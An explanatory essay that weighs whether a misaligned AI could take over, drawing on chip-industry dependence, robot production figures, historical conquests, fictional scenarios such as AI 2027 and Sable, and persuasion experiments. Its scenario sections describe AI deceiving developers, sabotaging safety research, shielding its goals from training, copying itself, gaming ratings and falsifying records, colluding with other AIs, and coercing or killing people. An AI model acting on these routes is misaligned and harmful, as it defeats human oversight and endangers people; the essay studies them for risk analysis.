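Lee imagines everyone who works in the chip industry vanishing and leaving their machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories. The workers have a great deal of tacit knowledge, meaning skills and facts learned on the job and never written down. A technician in Taiwan may know, for example, that a particular machine needs unusual settings to avoid a fault.

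Cotra replies that companies will train AI to do these workers' jobs before any catastrophe, because AI companies want far more chips than existing factories can make. Cotra also argues that a sufficiently intelligent AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and learn from its mistakes.

Lee isn't convinced that replacing the workers would be so profitable. Chip factories have already automated most of their routine tasks, and replacing the remaining staff would save wages without necessarily making the machines run faster. But Cotra expects the profits to come mainly from opening more factories. The United States has struggled to do this partly because too few people there have the right skills, and an AI with those skills could work in any number of factories at once.

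Learning by trial and error would be much riskier for an AI if everyone was already dead. While people are alive, a chip factory's operators can order a spare part from another company when a machine breaks down. If an AI had killed the suppliers, it would have to make the part itself, along with the machine that makes the part. Existing chips would keep working for years, but the AI would have to restart production before too many failed, and it couldn't know beforehand whether it had overlooked something important.

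However, an AI might not have to copy the present chip industry. People chose today's methods because they make chips cheaply in vast numbers. An AI that only needed to survive could use simpler machines that made far fewer chips at a much higher cost. It is unclear how much simpler those machines could be, and this may matter more than how quickly robots could learn to run a modern chip factory.

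Cotra also thinks that superintelligent AI might skip ordinary robots by directing people in laboratories to develop microscopic machines that copy themselves using common elements, much as bacteria do. Lee accepts that a sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find something like this, but he thinks it could take decades. Slow progress in robotics should reduce confidence in Cotra's forecast but not rule it out, because robot factories provide no evidence about microscopic machines.

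### How many robots exist and what they do

Companies shipped more than 38,000 humanoid robots in the first nine months of 2026, including more than 16,000 between July and September, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint reported in Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). That is more than twice the total for 2025, which Denain and Rivière (2026) put at about 16,000 in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*. Counts for the first half of 2026 differ, with Counterpoint Research (2026) counting more than 22,000 and TechNode (2026) reporting about 19,100.

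Few of these robots do the kind of work that would keep an AI running. Counterpoint found that more than 60% of those shipped in the first half of the year were for entertainment, research or producing data, including data for training other robots. Only 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses and logistics. Most of the growth since then has come from robots that serve customers in places like parks and shops.

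Factories rely much more on other kinds of robot. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR, 2026) counted 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025. Many can weld or lift better than any person, but they usually do one job in one place and couldn't leave the factory to repair a power line.

Denain and Rivière, of the research group Epoch AI, estimated how quickly production could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. They assumed that demand would surge at the end of 2027 and that money would be no obstacle.

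| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Clearly achievable yearly rate by end of 2030 | More ambitious but plausible rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 16,000 | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million |
| Four-legged | 81,000 | 2–5 million | 8–15 million |
| Drone | 16 million | 100–200 million | 300–500 million |

New factories take at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. The scarcest parts are reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. A typical humanoid needs an estimated six reducers of one common type, and the world makes about 3 million of those a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if nobody used the gears for anything else. Suppliers could expand, but robots with more dexterous hands would need many more gears each.

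Without such a surge in demand, growth would probably be slower. IDC (2026), a market research firm, expects companies to ship about 510,000 humanoids in 2030. At that rate, making 30 million would take almost 60 years, even if none broke, compared with three years at 10 million a year. Much of the disagreement between Cotra and Lee is therefore about whether robots will soon become useful enough for companies to build them on the scale of cars.

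The record so far partly supports both Cotra and Lee. Production is growing very quickly, as Cotra would expect, but growth from such a small base is a poor guide to the future, and many buyers want the robots for research or publicity. Lee predicted the robots' problems with hands and wear. Denain and Rivière leave out robots that build other robots and a superintelligence that manages the factories. Both could greatly speed up production and would be central to Cotra's forecast.

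### Taking power while still depending on people

An AI that was only just self-sufficient would still lose a lot by killing everyone. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra uses "adequacy" for the point at which AI can barely keep an industry going without people, and "supremacy" for the much later point at which the industry would produce more if people left it entirely.

Suppose an AI could make enough chips and power stations to survive without people, but losing its human workers would cut output by 95%. Even if output then doubled every year, it would take more than four years to recover. A fault that its robots couldn't fix might also destroy the AI. A careful AI would therefore have good reason to keep people alive until well after it could survive without them. Like the protection in Thompson's model, this reason would disappear once machines could fully replace people.

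An AI's dependence on people would protect them less if the AI were careless or desperate. It might attack because it wrongly believed it was self-sufficient, or because people were about to switch it off. It would probably fail to kill everyone and might destroy itself, but it could still kill billions.

An AI could also need people without having to obey them. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control of it while still relying on people for important physical work. They could pay those people, threaten them or deceive them about who was in charge. Lee can imagine a society in which an AI makes all the important decisions and people wear cameras and earpieces so it can tell them exactly what to do. He hopes people wouldn't put up with this, but he thinks it could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do.

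The workers' one great advantage would be that they could strike. But if AI also ran the hospitals, water supply and food deliveries, a strike that shut it down could kill many of the strikers. The workers would also have to realise that AI had taken over and agree on a response. The AI might give food or safety to those who kept working, which would make a strike harder to sustain.

The workers' power would depend heavily on their number. An AI would find it very difficult to coerce tens of millions of workers spread across many countries. If it needed only a few thousand, it could put them all in one guarded town, or find enough volunteers. Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI, though nobody has worked out the figure in detail. She would like researchers to do so and to track how it changes. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in *Import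 AI 462* that progress towards self-sufficient AI measures how much bargaining power people are losing.

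## Past conquests and written takeover scenarios

An AI that still needed people could take power if enough of them worked for it. Small groups of humans have conquered large societies by recruiting some of the people who lived there. Writers on AI cite these conquests as evidence that a takeover wouldn't need overwhelming force. They also write detailed fictional scenarios to show how a takeover might happen.

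### Three conquests by small forces

In 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the research group AI Impacts, compared three conquests from the early sixteenth century.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, hoping to conquer an Aztec empire of several million people. The emperor received him in the capital, Tenochtitlan, where Cortés took him hostage and ruled through him. When the city rebelled, the Spaniards fled with heavy losses. Cortés returned in 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, and took the city. The Spaniards later broke their treaties with these allies and ruled them too.

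Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, just as a civil war was ending. He told the emperor that he came in peace, then ambushed and captured him. Pizarro gave orders through his hostage for months before killing him, and the Spaniards then ruled through puppet emperors. They didn't fully control the region until 1572.

The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque wanted to control trade in the Indian Ocean by capturing its main ports. He usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, and some of his enemies had more cannons than he did. With local help he took Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511. Kokotajlo writes that Albuquerque had completed his plan by 1513. But Albuquerque attacked Aden, near the entrance to the Red Sea, that year and failed to take it.

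Cortés and Pizarro used manipulation and killing to gain power, then took land, gold and labour. Albuquerque relied more on open force and alliances, and mainly took control of trade.

Kokotajlo thinks the conquerors' weapons were better, but not by enough to explain their success. He guesses that they were also better at strategy and diplomacy because they had practised. The Portuguese, for example, had been seizing ports around Africa for more than a century. He infers that an AI might need only the kind of advantage Cortés had over the Aztecs to take over, not godlike technology or irresistible powers of persuasion. Kokotajlo suggests imagining a war between two groups of people in which the group with AI advisers wins, and by the end its advisers are in charge.

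### Disease and local allies

Matthew Barnett objected that Kokotajlo had underrated the role of disease. Smallpox killed the Inca emperor and his heir a few years before Pizarro arrived, and their deaths led to a civil war. By some estimates, smallpox killed 60–90% of the population within a few years.

Kokotajlo replied that disease didn't help Albuquerque, and that smallpox reached the Aztecs only after Cortés had captured their emperor. Smallpox also killed many of Cortés's allies. Even if disease kills 90% of the defenders, an invader who was outnumbered 10,000 to one is still outnumbered 1,000 to one. Barnett answered that a society that loses 90% of its people becomes far more than 90% weaker, because its chain of command collapses too. Kokotajlo added a caveat that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos, but withdrew it after reading three histories of the conquests. The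 caveat still seems right for Peru, where an epidemic had split the empire before Pizarro attacked.

Historians have also questioned the idea that small groups of Spaniards won these wars. Dyck (2024), in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, reviews eight recent books and argues that it is misleading to ask how so few men beat such large empires. By Kokotajlo's own figures, Spaniards were only about 1% of the army that took Tenochtitlan. Stefan Rinke, one of the historians Dyck reviews, treats the city's fall as the climax of a wider war between Mesoamerican peoples. Groups such as the Tlaxcalans joined the Spaniards to further their own political aims. According to the publisher's summary of Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, native people saw the conquest as a civil war in which the Spaniards played an important but secondary part.

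The invaders' technology didn't remain exclusive to them either. Dyck notes that the Incas captured horses and forced Spanish prisoners to make gunpowder.

Given these objections, the Spanish cases show that a newcomer can join an existing conflict, help one side to win and then take power from its allies, but not that a tiny group can defeat a large society by itself. An AI might similarly offer its services to a government that was losing a war. The government could accept even if it doubted that the AI was harmless, as long as it believed that losing the war would be worse.

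Another weakness of the comparison is that the Aztecs had almost no time to learn about the Spaniards, whereas people are building AI themselves and can study it first. But a superintelligence would have an advantage in intelligence that Cortés lacked.

### A company that became a government

The East India Company began as a trading business in London. After a hundred years, its head office had only 35 permanent employees, the historian William Dalrymple writes in the magazine Open.

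In 1757 bankers and merchants in Bengal turned against their ruler, Siraj ud-Daula, because they thought he threatened their income. They joined with discontented members of his army and asked the East India Company to send its private troops. Far Outliers' *Bengalis Recruit the East India Company, 1757* (2020) reproduces a passage from Dalrymple's *The Anarchy* explaining that the Company's intervention was not part of any plan to build an empire. The LSE Review of Books (2020) argues that the Company won the decisive Battle of Plassey mainly because the ruler's general, Mir Jafar, betrayed him, rather than because it had better weapons.

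The victory brought the Company about £2.5 million. In 1765 it gained the legal right to collect Bengal's taxes, which helped pay for more soldiers and more wars. By 1803 it effectively ruled almost all of India south of Delhi.

The Company used conspiracy and killing to gain power, but its most profitable route was expropriation through law. Most of the people it conquered survived, and its dependence on their taxes gave it a reason to keep them alive. Thompson's model predicts this kind of protection, but it was weak. When famine struck Bengal in 1769–70, the Company continued to collect taxes while more than a million people died.

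Of these four conquests, the East India Company's is the most similar to an AI gaining power through business. The Company wanted profit, local people invited it in, and its allies had reasons to agree to each step. But the British Parliament gradually restricted the Company and took over its Indian territories in 1858. The Company lost its power, although Indians were still disempowered. If a superintelligence behaved in the same way, people might have no comparable authority to appeal to.

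### What happened to the conquered

About 60 million people lived in the Americas in the late fifteenth century. Pruitt (2019) reports that disease, war, slavery and other brutality after Europeans arrived killed about 56 million, or around 90% of the indigenous population. These figures come from *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying* (Koch, Brierley and Maslin, 2019), which also examines whether the deaths cooled the climate as forests grew back on abandoned farmland.

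Disease killed most of the native people in Spain's American colonies, and the conquerors didn't plan it. They wanted workers, and forced many of the survivors to farm, mine and carry loads. But wanting workers didn't always keep people alive. In 1548, a Spanish chronicler estimated that only about 500 of the native Taíno remained on the Caribbean island of Hispaniola, Spain's first colony in the Americas.

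In Goa, Albuquerque treated people according to which side they had taken. He spared the property of Hindus, many of whom had supported him, and ordered his men to kill the Muslims who hadn't fled.

In past conquests, the losers almost always lost power and property, but complete extermination was much rarer. This is only mildly reassuring about AI, because conquerors usually wanted labour, taxes or allies, and a self-sufficient AI might have no use for any of these.

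### The conquests that failed

People remember successful conquests far better than failed ones, and this selection bias makes conquest look easier than it was. Kokotajlo considers the problem but argues that three such successes from one small region and period can't be a coincidence. He also says the conquistadors had few failures.

Several Spanish expeditions in the Americas failed. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated in Mexico, led an expedition to Florida. 300 of his men went ashore and lost contact with their ships, according to The American Scholar's *A Long Walk in the New World*. Only four people survived, according to Macmillan's page for a book about the expedition. Hernando de Soto returned from Peru as one of the richest men in Spain, but his own expedition to Florida failed and he died beside the Mississippi, according to American Heritage.

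Pedro de Alvarado, who had fought alongside Cortés, led an army across the snowbound Andes in 1534 to seize part of the Inca empire, but other Spaniards had got there first. Almost all of his 700 men joined these rivals, who paid him to leave (Vergara and Quiroz, 2024, *Extending Conquest History*). De Soto and Alvarado had both taken part in successful conquests before, so their failures suggest that experience was not enough to ensure success.

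The Mapuche of southern Chile held out much longer than the Aztecs or Incas, and by 1640 they clearly controlled their own territory. Vergara and Quiroz note that they lived in small, independent towns whose peacetime chiefs had limited authority. The Incas had a central government that ruled millions of people, so Pizarro could gain a great deal by capturing the emperor. An AI might similarly find it easier to take over where a few offices or computer systems control everything else.

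Selection bias can make small forces seem more likely to succeed than they are. If 30 expeditions each have a 10% chance of success, about three will succeed, and someone who has heard only of those three will think that small forces almost always win. But even with a low success rate, a takeover could still be likely if many AIs tried. If 30 made independent attempts, each with a 10% chance, the probability that at least one succeeded would be 96%. Real attempts wouldn't be independent, since an early failure would make people more alert to later ones.

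### Starting from similar events

Forecasters try to reduce selection bias by counting all events of a certain kind, including those where nothing dramatic happened. They call such a set a reference class. Freitas-Groff collected several reference classes for AI, including governments and companies, new inventions, faulty products, and the arrival of a much more intelligent species.

One of his calculations concerns inventions that people thought might cause extinction. None has, but that doesn't make the risk zero. His method starts with half an extinction and half a safe invention, then adds the real cases. With 20 inventions and no extinctions, it would give the next one a 0.5 ÷ 21 = 2.4% chance of causing extinction. Another common method starts with one of each, which gives 1 ÷ 22 = 4.5%. The answer depends heavily on these starting numbers and on which inventions count as threatening.

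Freitas-Groff's estimate of the share of species that die out because a much more capable one appears also depends on how the results are averaged. It is 6.7% with an ordinary weighted average and 0.5% with a geometric one, which gives extreme cases less influence. Some of the highest figures come from large animals that died out soon after humans arrived.

Across all his classes, estimates of the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, with averages between 0.03% and 4%. Estimates of the share of humanity's present resources that AI would control range from 5% to 60%, with averages between 16% and 26%. These figures are too uncertain to support many firm conclusions, but they count against treating the risk as negligible. They also suggest that AI is much more likely to take a large share of people's resources than to kill everyone.

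### *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo went on to work at OpenAI, and after leaving he wrote *AI 2027* (2025) with Scott Alexander and three others. In this scenario a fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up its own research. By autumn 2027 it has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. The company's staff find evidence that Agent-4 is deceiving them and sabotaging their safety research. A committee of company and government officials has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4, knowing that a Chinese project is only months behind.

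The scenario has two endings. In one, the committee continues development, and Agent-4 designs a successor that is secretly loyal to it. The successor wins the trust of politicians and generals, who use it to build up the armed forces and an enormous robot industry. It then makes a deal with China's AI, which is also misaligned, and the two AIs present the deal to people as a peace treaty. In 2030, when the AI no longer needs people, it kills almost all of them with biological weapons. In the other ending, the committee slows down and builds AI whose reasoning people can read. Humans stay in control, although a very small group holds most of the power.

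Much of the criticism has been about the dates. In June 2025 the blogger titotal showed that one of the curves behind the forecast would shoot upwards within a few years almost regardless of how capable AI was at the start. The scenario's creators revised their model. They had never been confident about 2027, and late in 2025 Kokotajlo said he expected the crucial advances around 2030. A delay of a few years is little evidence about whether a sufficiently capable AI could take over.

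Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made a more important objection. In the scenario, AI transforms medicine and industry before 2030, yet people barely improve their defences against engineered diseases and hacking. Buterin thinks the same progress would give them much better air filters, vaccines and computer security. The takeover could still work if people relied on the misaligned AI to design those defences, but it would be harder if they also had weaker AI they could trust.

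### The story of Sable

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, describes a fictional company, Galvanic, that runs its new AI, Sable, on a huge number of chips for one night to work on famous mathematical problems. Sable thinks in a form that people can't read and finds a way to stop further training from changing its goals. After Galvanic releases it, Sable copies itself onto other computers. It gets money by theft and fraud, recruits people who often don't know what they are working for, and holds back rival AI projects.

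Sable still needs human workers, so it doesn't try to kill everyone at once. It arranges the release of a virus that gives people cancer. The survivors need AI to design their treatments and to replace the workers who have died, so they give it more computers and robots. Sable uses these to become far more intelligent, and its machines eventually make the Earth uninhabitable.

Asterisk's review of the book objected that its argument depends on AI becoming much more capable very suddenly, and that Yudkowsky and Soares do little to justify this. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied that the argument doesn't depend on a sudden leap. The story would be less convincing without one, though, because people might have learned from weaker versions of Sable. Yudkowsky and Soares say that real events would almost certainly differ from the story and, as in their chess argument, claim to know who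 would win but not how.

### An economy already run by AI

In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano (2023) describes what he considers the most likely route to catastrophe. In his scenario, people have already put AI in charge of almost everything, so no AI has to escape. AI runs factories, data centres and investment firms, writes most computer code and would fight any war. Most people don't understand how any of this works, so they judge AI systems by their results.

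This gives the systems a reason to make results look better than they are. An AI might start by flattering the people who rate it, then write code that fools their tests, then falsify records. If people notice and punish the cheating, the AI may learn to be honest, or to cheat only when nobody can catch it. Christiano doesn't know which is more likely. The most extreme way to guarantee a good rating is to disempower humanity, so that nobody can correct the score.

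People would rely on other AI systems to catch one that misbehaved. Christiano compares the situation to a possible revolt. While each AI expects the others to stop it, they all behave. But if AIs trained in similar ways share the same flaw, they may all want to join a takeover that looks likely to succeed. If the first of a hundred systems will rebel alone, the second will rebel once one other has, the third once two have, and so on, then all hundred will rebel. If the second system waits for two others, the first rebels alone and the rest suppress it. A war or another crisis could set off the wider revolt by making human control look weaker.

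An audience member suggested training AI to treat human ratings only as evidence of what people want. Such an AI would have no reason to tamper with the ratings, because it would learn nothing about people's wishes by doing so. Christiano thought approaches like this were worth exploring but could fail if the AI started with wrong assumptions about people.

He called his conclusions speculative and put their probability in the tens of percent. Two months later he estimated a 22% chance of an AI takeover overall. He also expected researchers to find clear experimental evidence of these problems, if they were real, before they became catastrophic. But he worried that companies would respond to each failure by training the AI not to repeat it, which might teach the AI to wait for a bigger opportunity.

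| | *AI 2027*, first ending | Yudkowsky and Soares | Christiano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability at the start | One AI is better than any human at AI research | One AI makes a sudden leap but can't yet replace people | Many AIs already do most important work |
| Speed | Less than three years from discovery of the problem to extinction or near-extinction | A plan formed in one night, then a slower takeover | Years of growing reliance, then possibly a sudden collapse of control |
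| Routes used | Manipulation, then killing | Theft and manipulation, then killing | Deception, then seizure of systems the AIs already run |
| Dependence on human helpers | High until robots replace them | High until robots replace them | Low by the time of the takeover |
| Fate of people | The AI kills almost everyone | Everyone dies | People lose control, and their survival is left open |

### How likely is a detailed story?

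A coherent scenario is a reply to people who think a takeover is impossible because they can't imagine how it would start. Writing down the steps also makes it easier to find one that wouldn't work, as Buterin tried to do. But a coherent scenario can still be very unlikely, and each added detail makes it less likely.

| Detail added to the story | Chance of this detail if the rest is true | Chance of the whole story |
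|---|---|---|
| A misaligned AI takes over | – | 20% |
| It deceives its developers first | 60% | 12% |
| Fear of China leads the American government to give it military work | 40% | 4.8% |
| It kills most people with a disease | 30% | 1.4% |
| It does this in 2030 | 10% | 0.14% |

The full story has about a 1 in 700 chance, although many readers would find it more convincing than the first line alone. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this mistake in 1982 with professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. A second group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would then break off relations. The second group gave higher estimates, even though a break in relations after an invasion would also count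 as a break in the first group's question.

People who worry about takeover reply that the probabilities of many different paths add up. In this example, it would take 139 stories as likely as the last one to make up the original 20%, so disproving one would barely change the total.

This is a good reply to someone who rejects takeover because one scenario seems far-fetched. But inventing more scenarios doesn't make takeover more likely. All 139 scenarios need a misaligned AI that wants power and is capable enough to get it, so they would all fail if developers learned to give AI the right goals. The 20% estimate has to rest on evidence about those shared conditions. A new scenario should raise it only if it reveals a way to take over that people hadn't already taken into account.

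### Polls on a takeover with known technology

In 2023 Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, polled his Twitter followers to find out which step of a takeover they doubted. He asked them to assume that a superintelligence was loose on the internet and wanted to kill everyone. It could think much faster than people and copy itself, but it couldn't make itself more intelligent or invent fundamentally new technology.

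The AI's ten-step plan included making money, paying people to work for it, stopping anyone from creating a rival superintelligence, gaining power, putting its own people in control, automating the infrastructure and finally killing everyone. Mowshowitz asked whether each step would work if the earlier ones had.

Most respondents agreed that the AI could make money and hire people. They were most doubtful that it could stop rival superintelligences; 43.7% thought this would probably work and 48.6% thought it wouldn't. About a third thought some people would survive even after the AI had taken control and automated everything it needed. Asked about the whole plan, 34.1% expected it to succeed and 49.1% expected it to fail.

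Multiplying the answers for each step would have given the plan a much lower chance than that. Mowshowitz concluded that mostly the same people rejected step after step, probably because they didn't accept that any AI could be so capable. He thought people had a good separate reason to doubt only one step, stopping rivals. His followers weren't typical of the public, and their votes can't show whether the plan would work, but they do show that arguments over single steps, such as whether an AI could hire a criminal, will change few minds.

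Mowshowitz also noted that if modern societies are as easy to take over with money and hired help as he believed, it is strange that people don't do it more often. He suggested that human conspirators struggle to trust one another, have too little time and skill, and risk severe punishment for a reward that few of them want. A superintelligence that could run thousands of loyal copies of itself would avoid many of these problems. But one reader who agreed that societies looked this fragile still couldn't explain why they so rarely fell, which suggests that societies have defences the ten-step plan leaves out.

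## Experiments on how well AI persuades people

RAND's researchers concluded that an AI trying to cause extinction would need human help, and most takeover scenarios assume this too. An AI could pay or threaten people to get that help, but it might also talk them into it. In 2002 Yudkowsky tried to demonstrate this with a role-playing game called the AI box. He argued that a dangerous AI would persuade its makers to release it even if they sealed it in a computer that could only exchange text messages with them, a precaution some people thought would make it harmless. He played the AI in a private online chat that lasted at least two hours, and someone who disagreed with him played the gatekeeper. A gatekeeper who refused to release him would win $10 in the first game and $20 in the second.

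Both gatekeepers let him out. After people offered to bet thousands of dollars, he played three more games, winning one and losing two.

These games prove little about a real AI. There were only five, the gatekeepers were volunteers with an interest in the subject, and releasing a pretend AI endangered nobody. Both players promised never to reveal what they had said. Yudkowsky wanted to stop sceptics from reading the winning argument and insisting that it wouldn't have worked on them, but the secrecy also prevents anyone from finding out why the gatekeepers gave in. He calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". At most, they show that people who feel sure nobody could persuade them are sometimes wrong. A superintelligence might argue better than Yudkowsky, but a real gatekeeper would have far more to lose and might also need a committee's approval, which Yudkowsky suggested as a variant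 of the game.

### How researchers measure a change of opinion

Much better evidence comes from experiments with thousands of people. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had adults in the UK discuss politics with one of 19 AI models. Together, the conversations covered 707 issues, with the AI arguing for a position in each. The paper reports 76,977 participants, though Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, puts the number at more than 42,000.

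Each participant rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, talked to a model instructed to change their mind, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A control group gave ratings without having a persuasive conversation. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings. For example, if people who talked to the AI averaged 58 and the control group averaged 48, the AI moved opinion by 10 points.

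The most persuasive model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o from March 2025, shifted people's views by almost 12 points. Conversations with AI were 41–52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by AI.

An average shift of 10 points could mean that everyone moved slightly or that one person in ten changed their mind completely. Either might work equally well for an AI trying to win an election, but the second would be much more useful to one looking for a few committed helpers.

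### What makes an AI more persuasive

Larger models were only slightly more persuasive. Their persuasive effect grew by 1.59 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. At that rate, a thousandfold increase would add less than 5 points.

How developers trained a model after this initial stage mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points, more than the trend predicts for a hundredfold increase in computing power.

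Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models to persuade. They used tens of thousands of earlier conversations to teach a second model to predict which replies would change people's minds. The chatbot then wrote at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one that scored best. This made models that anyone can download 2.3 points more persuasive on average. One small model improved from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as an older version of GPT-4o. Models that companies had already trained extensively gained only about 0.6 points. Training models to imitate the most successful past conversations made no clear difference.

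Models told to use plenty of facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. No other strategy, including storytelling and appeals to moral values, worked as well.

Tailoring the argument to the individual added only 0.43 points. This is some evidence against the fear that AI will win people over by finding each person's weakness. But the models had only a few facts about each person, such as their age, politics and reasons for their opinion. An AI that had read someone's private messages for years might tailor its arguments much more effectively.

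The methods that made AI more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. Under the most persuasive combination of conditions, AI shifted people's views by 15.9 points on average, or 26.5 points among those who initially disagreed. About 30% of its claims under those conditions were inaccurate.

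The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. In *How do AI models persuade?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute, where several of the researchers work, suggests that the false claims may appear because a model that has to keep producing facts runs out of reliable ones.

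### AI against champion debaters

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could persuade people better than skilled humans could, using four experiments with 18,978 conversations. Participants exchanged text messages with a person or an AI without being told which. The human persuaders ranged from random members of the public to world debating champions, and the best could win £1,000.

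| Persuader | Experience and preparation | Average shift in opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | None | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | Typically about 10,000 conversations in their careers, and a week's notice of the issues | 6.9 points |
| Selected laypeople | Top performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | Semi-finalists or better in major international competitions, who chose the issues and did about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 points |
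| Elite debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 points |
| AI | Instructions to use facts and evidence | About 13 points |

The AI's advantage extended to people who opposed a policy at first. Of these, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of human persuaders.

The coaching tool let 43 of the debaters talk to the AI that had beaten them. It also showed them how far each of their conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have said in their place. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54% more factual claims. They became slightly more persuasive, but the improvement was small enough to be due to chance, and the AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

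Limiting the AI's message length and speed worked much better. It normally wrote 294 words per message and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. It also made fewer factual claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making false claims.

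The AI therefore seems to have won mainly by writing more, not by understanding people better than the debaters did. It might lose much of this advantage on the telephone, because a listener can't take in 294 words in a second. Even so, an AI that is only as persuasive as champion debaters could be a serious threat if it can hold thousands of conversations at once.

The results also bear on the chess argument, which depends on a much better player being able to find much better moves. Random laypeople moved opinion by 4.7 points and coached champions by 9.7, so large differences in skill and preparation added only 5 points. There may be a limit to how much skill can help in a short conversation with a stranger. A superintelligence might still find approaches that no human or current AI has thought of, but these experiments don't show that such approaches exist.

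Most of the effect also faded. After one month, people who had talked to GPT-4o in the 2025 experiments kept 36–42% of the change. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

### Getting people to act

Changing someone's opinion is useful to an AI mainly if it changes what they do. In the last of the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. The AI competed with canvassers from a company that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated, those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more. The AI's advantage was therefore 14.7 pence. Clark reported 10.8 pence, the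 figure in an earlier version of the paper, before it was revised in November. When the researchers offered participants another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on donations.

Other experiments used real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found that talking to an AI raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. To sign, people had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address.

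Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions. It was the least effective of eight strategies for getting them to sign, though all eight worked fairly well. The most effective strategy let the AI mix several techniques, such as emotional appeals and helping people plan exactly what they would do. Because the approaches that changed opinions most didn't produce the most signatures, it is risky to predict what an AI could get people to do from studies that measured only their opinions.

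The AI got signatures mostly from people who already sympathised with the petition, but it changed opinions mostly among people who didn't. So an AI looking for helpers might do best with people who already want something similar, such as employees with a grievance or activists who distrust their government. The petition results are much weaker evidence that it could make people act against their convictions.

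### How models differ

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared seven models from 2025 in two experiments with 19,145 people. They used two American issues, the minimum wage and college fees for illegal immigrants. They counted how many people ended up on the side the AI argued for instead of averaging ratings, so their figures aren't directly comparable with Hackenburg's.

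On college fees, talking to an AI increased support by 20.3 percentage points, while watching a real campaign advertisement increased it by 13.5. The advertisement lasted a minute at most and people couldn't reply to it, so the format may explain the difference as much as the AI's skill does.

Anthropic's Claude was the most persuasive model in both experiments, and xAI's Grok was generally the least persuasive. In the second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted 18.7% of people, GPT-5 15.6%, Gemini 3 14.7% and Grok 4 11.8%. Telling models to focus on information made Claude and Grok more persuasive but almost halved GPT-5's effect, from 20.4 percentage points to 11.0.

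In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) tested whether models were willing to try to persuade people, rather than how well they could do it. They asked models to argue for things that almost everyone considers harmful, including radicalisation and child sexual abuse. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 tried to persuade in fewer than 10% of cases. Google's Gemini 3 Pro almost always did, although Kowal and colleagues had earlier measured a rate of 35% for its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

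These tests show that developers can train a model to refuse such requests but don't always do so. They are more relevant to human misuse of AI than to AI takeover, because a misaligned AI would be persuading people for its own purposes. A model that refuses to write propaganda for a terrorist might still deceive its overseers.

### Why a takeover would be harder than an experiment

In the experiments, people lost almost nothing by changing their minds. Agreeing with an AI about the minimum wage had no consequences for them, and donors gave up a few pounds at most. A takeover could require an engineer to disable a security system, or an official to sign an order that might put them in prison. Even someone convinced by the AI's arguments could refuse because they were afraid, had promised not to do it, or thought they might be missing something. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that their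 results might not extend to decisions with higher stakes.

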